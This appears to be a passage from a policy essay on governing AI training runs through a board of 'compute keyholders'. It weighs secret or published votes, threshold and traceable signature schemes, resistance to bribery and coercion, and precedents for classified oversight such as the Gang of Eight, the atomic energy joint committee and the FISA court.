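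Individual votes are harder to separate from the rest. If every member who declines to sign explains why, as suggested earlier, named explanations would disclose their votes, and even anonymous ones may be easy to attribute on a board of seven. Party caps can also reveal how members voted. When a board of four Republicans and three Democrats approves a run with at least five signatures, everyone knows that at least one Democrat signed. Party leaders who cannot tell which one may punish all three. A secret ballot would also be useless if the chips displayed the name behind each signature, so the signing system has to match the rule on publication.

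### Publishing at once, later or never

Immediate publication is most valuable when people can still do something about a bad vote. Legislators could question the member at the next hearing, and journalists could compare members' votes with their employment histories. Immediate publication suits a domestic board if its members have secure jobs and outside experts can follow its work. It is much riskier where a president can dismiss members at will, because a single refusal may show the president whom to dismiss next.

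A delay lets some of these threats expire. After eight years, almost any American president in office at the time of the vote would have left, though the same party might still be in power. The delay would do less against a company or a criminal organisation, which can wait. In the bribery example, suppose a keyholder thinks the briber has a 10 per cent chance each year of going bankrupt, dying or breaking its word. The chance of payment after eight years is then 43 per cent, so the developer has to promise about $23 million for a decisive signature instead of $10 million. But the developer still expects never to pay, so the delay defeats the bribe only if keyholders stop believing the promise altogether.

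A delay also doesn't free members from thinking about their reputations. The Federal Reserve publishes its transcripts after five years, which was soon enough to change how people spoke. With an eight-year delay, the public would have had to wait until 2026 to see the votes cast on models in 2018. By then, the only useful thing voters could do with them would be to judge the character of anyone still on the board.

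If votes are never published, bribers can't look up whether a keyholder voted as agreed, but corrupt keyholders also don't have to fear that their votes will be exposed. The board should therefore keep a sealed record whether or not it publishes votes, and a court could open that record during a criminal investigation. A committee of legislators might also see it. Historians and safety researchers could also use it to compare each member's votes with what later became known about the models.

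If a president can dismiss the board's members, the best compromise is probably to publish names, decisions and edited reasons immediately, and individual votes after eight years. An international board might need a longer delay, because governments can punish their own nationals at any time. Publishing votes immediately would be much more attractive if a country could give its keyholders real protection from dismissal and bar them from working for developers for some years after they leave.

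Keyholders could undermine any period of secrecy by announcing their own votes. Mattozzi and Nakaguma assume that committee members cannot credibly do this, since otherwise everyone who had voted correctly would say so and voting would in effect be public. A president could similarly ask each of the seven keyholders to prove that she had signed, and assume that anyone who stayed silent had refused. The law would have to forbid keyholders to reveal their votes early, even to the person who appointed them, but let them report a threat or a bribe to the police.

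## Building secrecy or disclosure into the signatures

A law can require the board to keep its votes secret, but the licence that starts a training run may still identify who signed it. The developer's chips have to check that licence, so the developer gets a copy even if the board never publishes one. Conversely, if the signatures hide who made them, a later law ordering publication cannot recover the names. Engineers who choose a signature scheme therefore decide part of whether votes can be secret or public, perhaps before legislators have discussed it.

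Their choice may be hard to reverse. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that store the licence provider's public key in memory nobody can modify. One design that Ansari surveys does the same, and its small circuits can check only one compact type of signature. A legislature that wanted a different signature scheme might have to wait for a new generation of chips. The design by Petrie and colleagues leaves more room for change, since a group of states could sign software updates that alter the rules the chips enforce.

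### Three ways for five people to sign

The simplest joint approval is a document with five separate signatures. *Accountable-Subgroup Multisignatures* (Micali, Ohta and Reyzin, 2001) describes a more compact version, in which five members produce one joint signature as short as one person's, and anyone can confirm exactly who took part. In schemes of this type, the chip checks an equation of the form gᶻ = R × Pᶜ. R and z are the two parts of the signature, g is a fixed public number, c is calculated from the message and other public values, and P is the product of the signers' public keys. The chip needs a list of the signers to calculate P, so the list has to come with the signature, and a false list makes the equation fail.

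A private threshold signature hides which members signed. Each member holds a share of a single signing key. The shares are points on a curve, and the key is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis. Just as two points fix a straight line, five points fix a polynomial curve of degree four, so any five members can sign together without ever assembling the key in one place. A board of seven has 21 possible groups of five, and all of them use the same underlying key, so nobody can tell from the signature which group made it.

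Micali and colleagues think this anonymity can be dangerous. Company officers who could sell corporate assets with a mathematical guarantee of anonymity would be more tempted to enrich themselves. Attaching a list of names to a private signature does not help, because the signers can lie. Any two groups of five on the seven-member board share at least three members, so a false list could protect up to two signers by naming colleagues who had refused.

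Boneh and Komlo (2022), in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, combine the two approaches. The public cannot see who signed, but anyone with a secret tracing key can find out. The signature takes several steps to make:

- Five members make an accountable signature.
- A person or machine called the combiner encrypts it, so that only the tracing key can open it.
- The combiner attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted signature is valid and comes from enough members.
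- The chip checks the proof without learning any names.

In a faster version, the combiner encrypts only z. The tracer then tries possible groups in the equation until one fits, which takes at most 21 attempts for the seven-member board. For a board of that size, one form of this signature contains 30 large numbers, compared with two for an ordinary signature. It is still only about a kilobyte, but checking the proof would probably be too much for the smallest circuits Ansari describes.

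The scheme also protects members who refuse to sign. Even if corrupt keyholders obtained the tracing key and the combiner's key, they could not make a signature that traced to a colleague who had not signed, as long as her own key was safe.

| Scheme | What the developer and the public learn from an approval | What an investigator can learn later |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable multisignature | Which of the 21 groups signed | The same |
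| Private threshold signature | Only that enough members signed | Nothing more |
| Traceable threshold signature | Only that enough members signed | Which group signed, using the tracing key |

Signatures in Boneh and Komlo's scheme become accountable if somebody publishes the tracing key, and permanently private if every copy of the key is destroyed. The scheme can also enforce more complicated rules, such as requiring signatures from two separate groups. The board could therefore require at least one signature from outside the largest party without revealing whose it was.

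None of these schemes records refusals. If three members refuse and the run stays blocked, there is no completed signature to trace. The tracing key could expose a member who took a bribe to release a dangerous run, but not one who took a bribe to block a competitor.

The signature may not record everyone who wanted to approve. If all seven members are willing to sign but the chip requires only five signatures, whoever collects them can leave two members out. Micali and colleagues call this person a potential "guardian angel" for a member who wants a document approved but would rather not take responsibility for it. In their own scheme, members agree on the list of signers before signing. This removes the collector's discretion, but it also tells each signer what four colleagues intend to do, which works against the sealed, simultaneous votes that would stop members copying one another. A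 board that wanted a complete voting record would have to keep one separately.

### What an approval gives away

Even a perfectly private signature cannot stop people drawing conclusions from the result. In *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson count an election as private if an outsider cannot guess anyone's vote better than the totals alone would allow. A unanimous election can meet this definition and still reveal every vote.

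Under a unanimity rule, every approval reveals how all seven members voted, because a run can start only if all of them signed. A refusal reveals only that at least one member said no. If one signature were enough to start a run, every refusal would reveal all seven votes, and an approval would reveal only that at least one member signed.

The five-of-seven rule gives members some cover, but not much if outsiders already know something about the vote.

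| What an outsider already knows about an approved run | Groups of five that could have signed |
|---|---|
| Only the five-of-seven rule | 21 |
| One member refused | 6 |
| All four members of the larger party signed | 3 |
| Two members refused | 1 |

Two published dissents therefore identify all five signers, whatever scheme the chips use.

The keyholder under the most pressure may have the least privacy. Suppose a training run needs signatures from five of seven keyholders, and a president is sure that four will sign and two will refuse. He can then tell whether the seventh signed by whether the run starts. Juels and colleagues show that this problem affects every voting system, because protection from coercion depends on the coercer being uncertain about how other people will vote. An election authority can add to that uncertainty by mixing in blank and invalid ballots, but doing the same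 here would not hide the seventh keyholder's choice, because the president can still see whether the run starts.

National elections rarely have this problem. Kellogg Insight's *Happy Voters or Happy Outcomes?* reports the researcher Gradwohl's view that the totals in a large electorate reveal "almost nothing" about any one voter. His model supports secret voting in small committees, with only the winning option announced. For the board, the start of the run would announce the result, and that is already enough to expose a swing voter.

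### Who should hold the tracing key

A president with the tracing key could identify keyholders to dismiss, so nobody the president can dismiss should hold it alone. A court is the most obvious alternative, since judges already decide when police may search private records. A legislative committee could act without waiting for a prosecutor, but its majority may belong to the president's party, and its members may leak. The board's own staff would be a poor choice because they might protect their employers.

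Whoever holds the key can open every signature made under the same public key, including future ones, so a judge who obtained it to investigate one approval could read all the others. Boneh and Komlo's scheme allows the key to be divided among several holders, and it would be safer to have them jointly decrypt one signature at a time. The encryption that Juels and colleagues use already works this way, since a quorum can decrypt a message without leaking anything else.

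A judge, a legislator from the governing party and one from the opposition might each hold a share of the tracing key. If all three had to agree, either party could protect a corrupt keyholder by refusing. If any two were enough, the governing party would still need the judge or the opposition to trace a signer, and tracing would still be possible if one share were lost. Micali and colleagues warn about the risk of such a loss in a related kind of scheme, where somebody could avoid accountability by destroying the computer of the only manager able to identify signers.

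Joint custody does not by itself reveal to the public when the holders have used the key. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2023) criticises Boneh and Komlo's scheme for relying on one combiner and one tracer and for letting tracing happen without witnesses. It proposes spreading both jobs among several parties and having notaries authorise each trace in a form the public can verify. This would make secret tracing harder, unless the notaries also answered to the president.

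The combiner is a weak point because it sees who signs, so a president who controlled it would not need the tracing key to identify the signers. Boneh and Komlo reject the seemingly simpler option of having the combiner keep a list of signers, because corrupt members could get the combiner to leave them off the list or delete their names afterwards.

The law also has to say what justifies a trace. The strongest reason is specific evidence that somebody bribed or threatened a member over a particular approval. An accusation alone should not be enough, because a president can arrange one, and Lisa Cook's case at the Federal Reserve shows how quickly an accusation can lead to an attempted dismissal. A released model that later does serious harm is a harder case. Tracing might reveal corruption, but if every bad outcome led to a trace, members would have a strong reason to refuse difficult applications,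 since nobody can trace a refusal.

If the law required the board to publish votes after eight years, the holders of the tracing key would have to trace each approval as it reached that age. Publishing the key instead would also reveal who signed recent approvals. Replacing the tracing key every year would limit the damage from a leak, but it would also change the public key that the chips check, so it would work only with chips that accept updates.

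### Members who can prove how they signed

Secrecy prevents bribery only if members cannot prove how they voted. In a polling booth, a voter can take a bribe, vote as she likes and lie about it. Tuinstra and Benaloh (1994), in *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections*, pointed out that earlier cryptographic voting systems lacked this protection because voters could keep a receipt proving how they had voted, which made it practical to buy votes or threaten voters.

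Such systems lacked coercion resistance. *Coercion-Resistance and Receipt-Freeness in Electronic Voting* (Delaune, Kremer and Ryan, 2006) informally defines this to mean that a voter cannot prove to a coercer how she voted, even if she cooperates with him. A keyholder who could prove that she signed could sell the proof to a developer or be forced to show it to a president. Private signatures would then protect the members from the public but not from the people most likely to corrupt them.

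Boneh and Komlo do not promise coercion resistance. They note that members who helped make a signature may be able to recognise it from random numbers they used while signing. Recognising a signature does not prove to anyone else that a member helped make it, but saving those numbers might help the member prove it. They suggest that the combiner could scramble part of the signature to prevent recognition, and leave the details for future work.

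Juels and colleagues argue that preventing receipts is not enough, because a coercer can demand a voter's secret key and vote in her place, or order her not to vote and watch whether she does. To counter the first threat, they let the voter hand over a fake key that looks real to the coercer. The system accepts ballots cast with the fake key but silently leaves them out of the count, and the voter can still vote with her real key. To counter the second, voters need an anonymous channel, so that nobody can see who has voted.

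Both remedies are weaker on a board of seven. If a president collected five keys and the run failed to start, he would know that at least one was fake. An anonymous channel does little against somebody who wants to block a run, because he needs to keep only three members from taking part and can tell from the result whether he succeeded.

The board could first hold a coercion-resistant ballot, then have a separate system sign the licence if five of the seven members voted yes. But the officials who ran that system would control the signature. In Juels and colleagues' scheme, the count is safe as long as only a minority of these officials are corrupt. A corrupt majority could start a run that the board had refused, which would make those officials the real keyholders.

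### Meetings, logs and stolen keys

Keyholders will presumably discuss an application before they vote, so each will learn roughly what the others think. The vote itself may not be private either. Blanchard, Selker and Sherman, who study voting in boardrooms, observe that it is hard to hide a ballot from your neighbour at a conference table. One member can then reveal her six colleagues' votes as well as her own.

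Electronic records could reveal nearly as much. A signing device may log when its owner used it, and network records may show which five devices contacted the combiner that afternoon. Building passes, calendars and security camera footage could supply any missing details. The board could reduce these traces by making all seven members connect at the same time and send messages of the same length, whether or not they sign. It could also delete logs quickly, though investigators might later need them to trace a break-in.

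A traced signature shows whose keys were used, but not who used them. After five years, a thief who stole one member's key each year would have enough to release a run. *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, by Boneh, Partap and Rotem, offers a partial defence. Members periodically replace their key shares, so a thief could not combine shares stolen before a replacement with newer ones. The public key stays the same, so the chips would not need an update.

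Nobody has built any of this for AI chips. Accountable signatures are the most familiar of the three, since financial firms use them widely and Bitcoin users routinely require several signatures for one payment. Intel sells licences that unlock extra features on some of its chips, but those enforce a commercial contract and do not need a committee's approval. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still lists tamper-resistant hardware and the enforcement of limits on computing as unsolved problems. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, August 2026) found that mainstream AI developers had not yet seriously adopted decentralised governance.

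## Overseeing decisions that must stay classified

A court can use a tracing key to identify which keyholders approved a run, but not to judge whether they were right to do so. That requires somebody to read the evidence, some of which will be too dangerous or sensitive to publish.

Fully explaining a refusal may reveal a dangerous method, and explaining an approval can be just as difficult. The board might approve a run because the developer fixed a weakness in its data centre that other data centres still have, or because spies learned that a foreign rival was further behind than people feared. If the applicant is an army or an intelligence agency, the run itself may be secret.

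Some of these secrets expire, such as a weakness in data centres that everybody has since repaired, but instructions for making a virus more contagious could stay dangerous for decades. Until a secret expires, the public has to rely on somebody with a security clearance to check the board's work. Governments have overseen spying and nuclear weapons in several ways, which differ in what the overseer knows, when they learn it, and whether they can stop anything.

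| Arrangement | What the overseer knows | When | Power to stop the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to a few legislators | What officials choose to put in a briefing | Usually beforehand | None |
| A strong joint committee | Nearly everything, with expert staff to read it | Continuously | Indirect, through laws and budgets |
| Prior authorisation | What the applicant puts in the application | Beforehand | Yes, if the government applies at all |

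### Telling eight leaders

In American law, a covert action is an attempt by the government to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding its involvement. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (50 U.S.C. 3093) requires the president to first sign a finding, a written decision that the action supports identifiable foreign policy aims and is important to national security. In an emergency, the president may decide first and put the finding in writing within 48 hours. The finding must name every agency with a significant role, and it cannot authorise anything that violates the Constitution or a statute.

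The president normally has to report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action begins. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", he may tell only the Gang of Eight, who are both parties' leaders in each chamber and the two most senior members of each intelligence committee. He must give them written reasons for leaving out the other committee members. After 180 days he must either give the full committees access to the finding or give the eight a new statement of reasons, and the law does not limit how many times he can issue a new statement. The other committee members learn only that a finding exists and roughly what it concerns.

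None of the eight members of Congress notified of a sensitive covert action can veto it. Senator Howard Baker made sure of that when Congress wrote the rule in 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. They can object in private or try to cut off the money. The Central Intelligence Agency usually pays for a new covert action from a reserve that Congress refills each year. The committees could decline to refill it, but the eight would first have to tell their colleagues why.

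The rule dates from the Iran hostage crisis. President Jimmy Carter had kept a rescue attempt from the intelligence committees until it was over, and Senator Birch Bayh suggested that future presidents could at least tell a few members. The sponsors expected the committees to write procedures for the eight to follow in deciding when the full committees should hear about an action. The Congressional Research Service found no sign of such procedures in the committees' rules.

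A president can also tell nobody in advance, provided he later informs the full committees "in a timely fashion". In 1986, leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee got William Casey, the director of central intelligence, to promise in writing that he would give notice before the first delivery of significant military equipment in any continuing operation. They reportedly signed the agreement several months after President Reagan had secretly authorised the transfer of missiles to Iran (Congressional Research Service, 2006). A Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales that November.

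### Informed but unable to object

In October 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept, without warrants, international communications of people in the United States whom it suspected of links to al-Qaeda. Officials briefed the leaders of the two congressional intelligence committees that month. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2009 that the NSA had given members of Congress and their staff about 49 briefings by January 2007, 17 of them before the press exposed the programme in December 2005.

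Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, first heard about the programme in July 2003 and sent a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day (UPI, 2005). He wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities", according to *Democrats say briefings on domestic wiretapping weren't approvals* (Shrader, 2005). He also regretted that secrecy stopped him from asking anyone for advice. In a later statement, reposted by the partisan blog AMERICAblog in *Bush lied during his press conference when he said Congress had approved* (2005), Rockefeller complained that the administration had forbidden the briefed members to tell even their colleagues on the intelligence committees.

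His Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, remembered it differently, telling The Washington Times (2005) that Rockefeller could have raised his concerns with him or with other briefed members, and that he recalled only vocal support. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA when the programme began, told the inspectors general that no member had ever suggested stopping it. This is compatible with the letter, because a senator who says he cannot evaluate a programme has not asked anyone to end it. Still, the briefings had given Congress very little control, and they gave the president political cover once the story was out, when the White House answered critics in Congress that "they were briefed and informed".

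Rockefeller had other options. Roberts said Rockefeller could have asked for committee action or legislation, though it is hard to campaign for a bill against a programme that nobody else is allowed to know about. The Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in Congress, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read out parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A member who disclosed a current operation this way could expect to lose access to secrets and might endanger people.

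The limited briefings may not have been lawful. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Dennis Blair, who became director of national intelligence in 2009, told senators that the surveillance was not a covert action, so the rule allowing notice to only a few members of Congress should not have applied. The statute's definition of covert action excludes activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence. It would also exclude most secret training runs, since training a model does not by itself influence conditions abroad. A keyholder law would therefore need its own rules on notice.

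### What secrecy did to the legal review

The White House restricted access inside the government as well. Until 2003, John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel allowed to work on the programme, and his supervisor did not know about this work. Yoo's opinions omitted a leading Supreme Court case on the limits of presidential power. They also omitted a clause in the surveillance law that allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war. This clause suggests that Congress meant to restrict wartime surveillance after that period.

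Two other lawyers, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, gained access in 2003 and noticed the problems. The attorney general had signed each renewal of the programme, but in March 2004 the department refused to provide the signature. Bush first renewed the programme without it, then changed parts of the programme after several senior officials prepared to resign. Lawyers with the power to withhold a signature had achieved more than a string of congressional briefings, but they could use that power only after the White House had let them read the file. The inspectors general concluded that excessive secrecy had prevented the department from properly reviewing the programme's legality at the start.

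Excluding legislators also did little to protect the secret. After receiving Bush's order, Hayden explained it to 80 or 90 people in a conference room. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a secret in a given year, ninety people have about a 60 per cent chance of producing at least one leak. Also telling four legislators raises this to 61 per cent, and telling thirty legislators and staff instead raises it to 70 per cent. Hundreds of engineers may know about a large training run, so a dozen well-chosen overseers would add little to the risk that its existence became public. They would add more to the risk of leaking a dangerous method that only five people knew.

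### A committee with a right to know

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1946–1977) had far more access than the Gang of Eight. Each chamber supplied nine members, at most five of them from one party. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the American nuclear programme, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee had its own staff with security clearances and, unlike most joint committees, could write bills and send them to the House and Senate.

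From 1954, agreements to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries could take effect only after they had been before the committee for 30 days. A delay like this gives overseers time to find an expert, ask questions and persuade colleagues. It causes little disruption when officials plan the decision months ahead, as developers do with large training runs.

The committee's access sometimes improved safety. In late 1960, some of its members toured American nuclear weapons sites in Europe and found that, at some bases, a single American sentry was the only barrier between the bombs and an allied air force. Their report to President Kennedy helped persuade him to order permissive action links, the coded locks that now serve as a precedent for compute keyholders.

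The dispute over the Fermi reactor near Detroit is closer to the work of a licensing board. In 1956, when a group of companies wanted to build the reactor, the Atomic Energy Commission's own panel of safety experts advised that there was too little evidence that the design was safe. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and would not publish the panel's report. Senator Clinton Anderson, the joint committee's chairman, attacked the decision, and in 1957 Congress required the commission to publish such reports and hold hearings. The reactor was built, and part of its fuel melted in 1966, apparently without injuring anyone.

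Wider access also created security risks. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a secret extract from the committee staff's history of the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train to Washington. Investigators never found it.

### How civilians lost custody of the bombs

At first the Atomic Energy Commission held nuclear weapons as well as supervising them. Early bombs had a removable core of plutonium or uranium, and civilian custodians kept the cores, so the armed forces could not use a bomb until a civilian handed over its core. In 1948 the military asked for custody, and President Truman refused.

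The arrangement then ended in stages. In April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman transferred nine cores to the Air Force for possible use in Asia. Eisenhower transferred many more weapons, because commanders argued that they could not respond to a surprise attack if they first had to collect the cores. By the late 1950s, engineers were building bombs with the core sealed inside, so the custodians no longer had a separate core to withhold. Johnson ordered the transfer of the remaining finished weapons in 1967.

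None of these transfers needed a new law, because the 1946 act let the president direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. The joint committee could complain but had no veto. The civilians kept custody only as long as the president wanted, so they never had a keyholder's power to refuse.

Compute keyholders could lose control of compute in much the same way. During a crisis, a president might ask for a few unlocked clusters, perhaps to defend against cyberattacks, and then ask for more. Manufacturers might later sell the army a faster chip without a guarantee processor. To prevent this, the law would have to forbid the president to exempt clusters by order and require the legislature to vote on each exemption, which would expire on a set date. Even then, legislators would probably approve most requests in wartime.

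### When overseers become advocates

The joint committee also shows the risk that a powerful overseer can become an advocate for what it oversees. In late 1949, a majority of the Atomic Energy Commission and its main scientific advisers opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but Senator Brien McMahon, the committee's chair, lobbied Truman for it. Members later pressed for more civilian reactors and for a nuclear-powered bomber, which cost about $1 billion before Kennedy cancelled it. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957, named after two members, capped the nuclear industry's liability for an accident.

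In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal argued that the committee had in effect joined the executive in running the programme. Part of the explanation is that legislators from states with nuclear facilities wanted to serve on it. Anderson came from New Mexico, home of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Senator Henry Jackson came from Washington State, where the government made plutonium, and Albert Gore senior came from Tennessee, where it enriched uranium. Secrecy made the problem worse, because outsiders who disagreed with the committee couldn't see the evidence.

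By the 1970s, critics objected that the same institutions were both promoting nuclear power and judging its safety. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977. The committee's defenders could fairly reply that its enthusiasm for nuclear power had not stopped it from fighting over the Fermi reactor or inspecting bases in Europe. Members who cared less about nuclear power might not have done this work.

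An AI committee would probably attract legislators from places with laboratories and data centres, as well as those who most fear AI, who could become advocates for refusal. Fixed terms would help keep the committee from becoming insular, but members could have to leave just as they had learned the subject. This was part of the reason senators dropped the Senate Intelligence Committee's eight-year limit in 2004.

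### Approval before the action

Judges and independent commissioners already approve some secret government activities in advance. Their power is the closest to a keyholder's, but they mostly apply familiar legal tests to surveillance, while keyholders would judge the safety of a new technology.

| Body | Who decides | What they check | What the government can do after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
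| US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | One of eleven federal judges chosen by the chief justice | Whether the application meets the surveillance law | Appeal to a special court |
| UK "double lock" | A minister, then a judicial commissioner | Whether the minister's reasons are legally sound | Ask the chief commissioner to decide |
| Dutch TIB | Three members, at least two of them with experience as judges | Whether the minister's permission is lawful | Appeal some decisions to the highest administrative court |
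| Canada's Intelligence Commissioner | One retired judge | Whether the minister's conclusions are reasonable | Submit a revised authorisation |

The British and Dutch bodies consider thousands of requests a year. Canada's commissioner handles around ten, each of which may cover a whole programme for up to a year. A keyholder board's caseload would probably be closer to Canada's. The Canadian commissioner must give written reasons within 30 days and publishes them with secret passages removed, which suggests that a body with fewer cases can explain its decisions better.

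Prior authorisation does not constrain a government that never applies for it. The American surveillance court existed throughout the warrantless programme, but the White House did not apply to it. Until January 2006, the presiding judge was the only member of the court who knew about the programme, and had no application to refuse. Keyholders would be a stronger check, because a locked chip will not run without their signatures, even if the government decides that the law does not apply. This advantage would disappear wherever the government had chips without locks.

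The Netherlands has moved part of its oversight from before an operation to during it. Intelligence agencies complained that hackers changed servers faster than the TIB could approve new requests. A temporary law that took effect in 2024 lets the agencies adapt some operations without new approval, while a separate review committee monitors them and can order them to stop. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical expert, had resigned over the plan in 2022. Engineers also change training runs after approval, by adding data or extending the run. The board could use a similar system for minor changes if it could suspend the computation quickly.

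### Reading a low refusal rate

All these bodies approve most of the requests they review. The TIB has typically refused a few per cent, and British commissioners refuse very few warrants. From 1979 to 2012, the American surveillance court refused 11 applications out of about 33,900, or 0.03 per cent, and critics called the court a rubber stamp.

That figure counted only final applications. Government lawyers usually submitted a draft first and could revise or withdraw it if the court's staff or a judge had doubts. In 2013 the presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that the court had obtained substantive changes to 24 per cent of applications over three months. The federal courts later began publishing their own count, which includes proposals that the government withdrew after learning that a judge would not approve them.

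| Year | Applications | Refused outright | Refused in part | Approved with changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,752 | 9 (0.5%) | 26 (1.5%) | 339 (19%) |
| 2017 | 1,614 | 26 (1.6%) | 50 (3.1%) | 391 (24%) |
| 2018 | 1,318 | 30 (2.3%) | 42 (3.2%) | 261 (20%) |

An outsider can't judge from even the better count whether the judges are good at their job. Suppose that only 1 in 100 applications to a strict reviewer is bad, because applicants know she catches 90 per cent of bad ones. She also wrongly refuses about 1 good application in 1,000, so she refuses about 1 per cent of all applications. A deferential colleague receives 10 bad applications in every 100, catches one of them and never refuses a good one. He also refuses 1 per cent, but he approves 90 times as many bad applications as she does.

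Judges may defer to the government without sympathizing with it, because they normally hear only its side and no lawyer for the target can point out mistakes. In 2016 and 2017, four judges in turn approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications. In Britain, the chief commissioner concluded in 2019 that MI5, the domestic security service, had given his colleagues an account of its handling of intercepted data that could not be reconciled with what it knew was happening.

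Auditors can tell the strict reviewer from the deferential one by checking a random sample of approvals against the original evidence. If they checked 50 of the deferential reviewer's approvals and recognised every bad one, the chance of finding no bad approvals would be less than 1 per cent. A keyholder board might have only 20 approvals to check, which would raise that chance to about 15 per cent. The inspector general tried such an audit after the Page case and found apparent errors or unsupported facts in all 25 applications it could check. The Justice Department later argued that only two errors in the wider sample of 29 were material, so the parties to an audit need to agree beforehand what counts as a serious mistake.

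A board of keyholders should therefore record the drafts developers withdraw, the conditions it imposes and the changes it obtains, as well as its refusals. A high refusal rate is no better evidence of careful judgement than a low one, since most refusals in the earlier example of a hundred runs were mistakes.

### Fitting oversight to the seven-member board

The board itself would authorise runs in advance. Its overseers should monitor it without holding a veto of their own, since a second veto would prevent more safe runs from starting. A joint committee of twelve legislators, split equally between the government's side and the opposition, could oversee the board.

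Forethought urges governments to increase oversight of frontier AI projects and to build technical capacity in the legislature. It also asks developers to share information about what their models can do and how they use compute. This information needs to reach legislators from all major parties, because the head of government is one of the people most likely to misuse the technology, and legislators from that leader's own party may prefer not to ask.

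The committee would receive the board's classified reasons for every approval and refusal, with the signers' names removed so that the president's allies could not pass them on. Unlike Rockefeller, each member could bring a lawyer and a technical adviser, both with clearances, take notes that stay in a secure room, and discuss the case with the other eleven. After the board approved a run, the chips would not accept its licence for 14 days. In an emergency, the board could shorten the wait by explaining why in writing.

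During those two weeks, any four committee members could send an approval back to the board once, as long as the four included both government and opposition legislators. The board would then have to answer their written objections and vote again. If the committee sent back every approval and the second votes were independent of the first, the board would block 27 per cent of safe runs instead of 15 per cent, so members should use this power only when they have serious doubts. The committee could also ask the board to reconsider a refusal, but it could not approve a run itself.

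A cleared specialist should argue against each application before the board, since otherwise the keyholders would hear mainly from the developer. The American surveillance court has been able to appoint outside lawyers for important cases since 2015. The board would also need to adopt the 180-day rule for secrecy, but without the loophole that lets officials keep embarrassing evidence secret just by restating their reasons. Each extension could require the agreement of at least one opposition member of the committee.

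Even with these rules, the committee would still depend on the honesty of whoever prepared the files. Auditors working for the committee should be able to visit data centres and read original test logs without the board's permission. The 1960 tour of European bases revealed a danger that no briefing in Washington had made clear.

### The proposed committees on AI

Congress does not yet have a committee that could do this work, but several people want one. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, a November 2026 proposal from the Center for American Progress, is about automated AI research and development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. It says the possible threat to the world is urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

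Other proposals cover only one chamber. In September 2026, Senator Ben Ray Luján asked the Senate's leaders for a bipartisan select committee on AI, two weeks after Senator Ruben Gallego made a similar request. Luján's committee would hold hearings, coordinate existing committees' work and recommend policies, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). His letter does not specify its membership or detailed jurisdiction. House Democrats were considering a House select committee if they won the midterm elections, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. The article adds that earlier working groups on AI never got beyond basic proposals and road maps.

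A joint committee would oversee keyholders better than separate House and Senate committees, since fewer people would need access to each secret and the board could not tell the two chambers different things. Hearings and recommendations would not be enough to oversee classified approvals, so the committee would also need a legal right to the board's files, staff who can understand a safety case, and auditors with access to data centres. Congress could hire and train the staff and auditors before any keyholder takes office. If it waits until the board exists, the committee will probably have to learn the subject from the board and the developers it is supposed to check.

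## Getting the scheme through a legislature or a treaty

Somebody has to give the keyholders their power before a committee can oversee them. A president could try to do it by executive order, or AI companies could agree among themselves to wait for outside signatures. Either would be much quicker than passing a law, but a law has a stronger claim to public consent and is harder to abandon.

Legislators vote on a law by name, so voters can find out who supported the keyholders. An executive order has a single author, and nobody elects the people who write company pledges. Orders are also easy to undo. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that Joe Biden signed the main American order on AI in October 2023 and Donald Trump rescinded it less than fifteen months later, on the day he returned to office. An order also can't do everything a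 law can. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. A president who ordered private companies to obtain five signatures before using their own chips would probably face the same objection.

Congress can also repeal a law through the same process it used to pass it. Opponents of a board would find the Senate votes to abolish it just as hard to get as its supporters found the votes to create it. This protection is incomplete, because a president who dislikes the board can leave its seats empty.

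### American policy in December 2026

No federal law requires anyone's approval for a large training run. The closest thing to official policy is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says his administration had briefly considered licensing the most powerful models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports, citing one source, that some people involved wanted mandatory testing, but that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, kept it voluntary and secured a shorter testing period.

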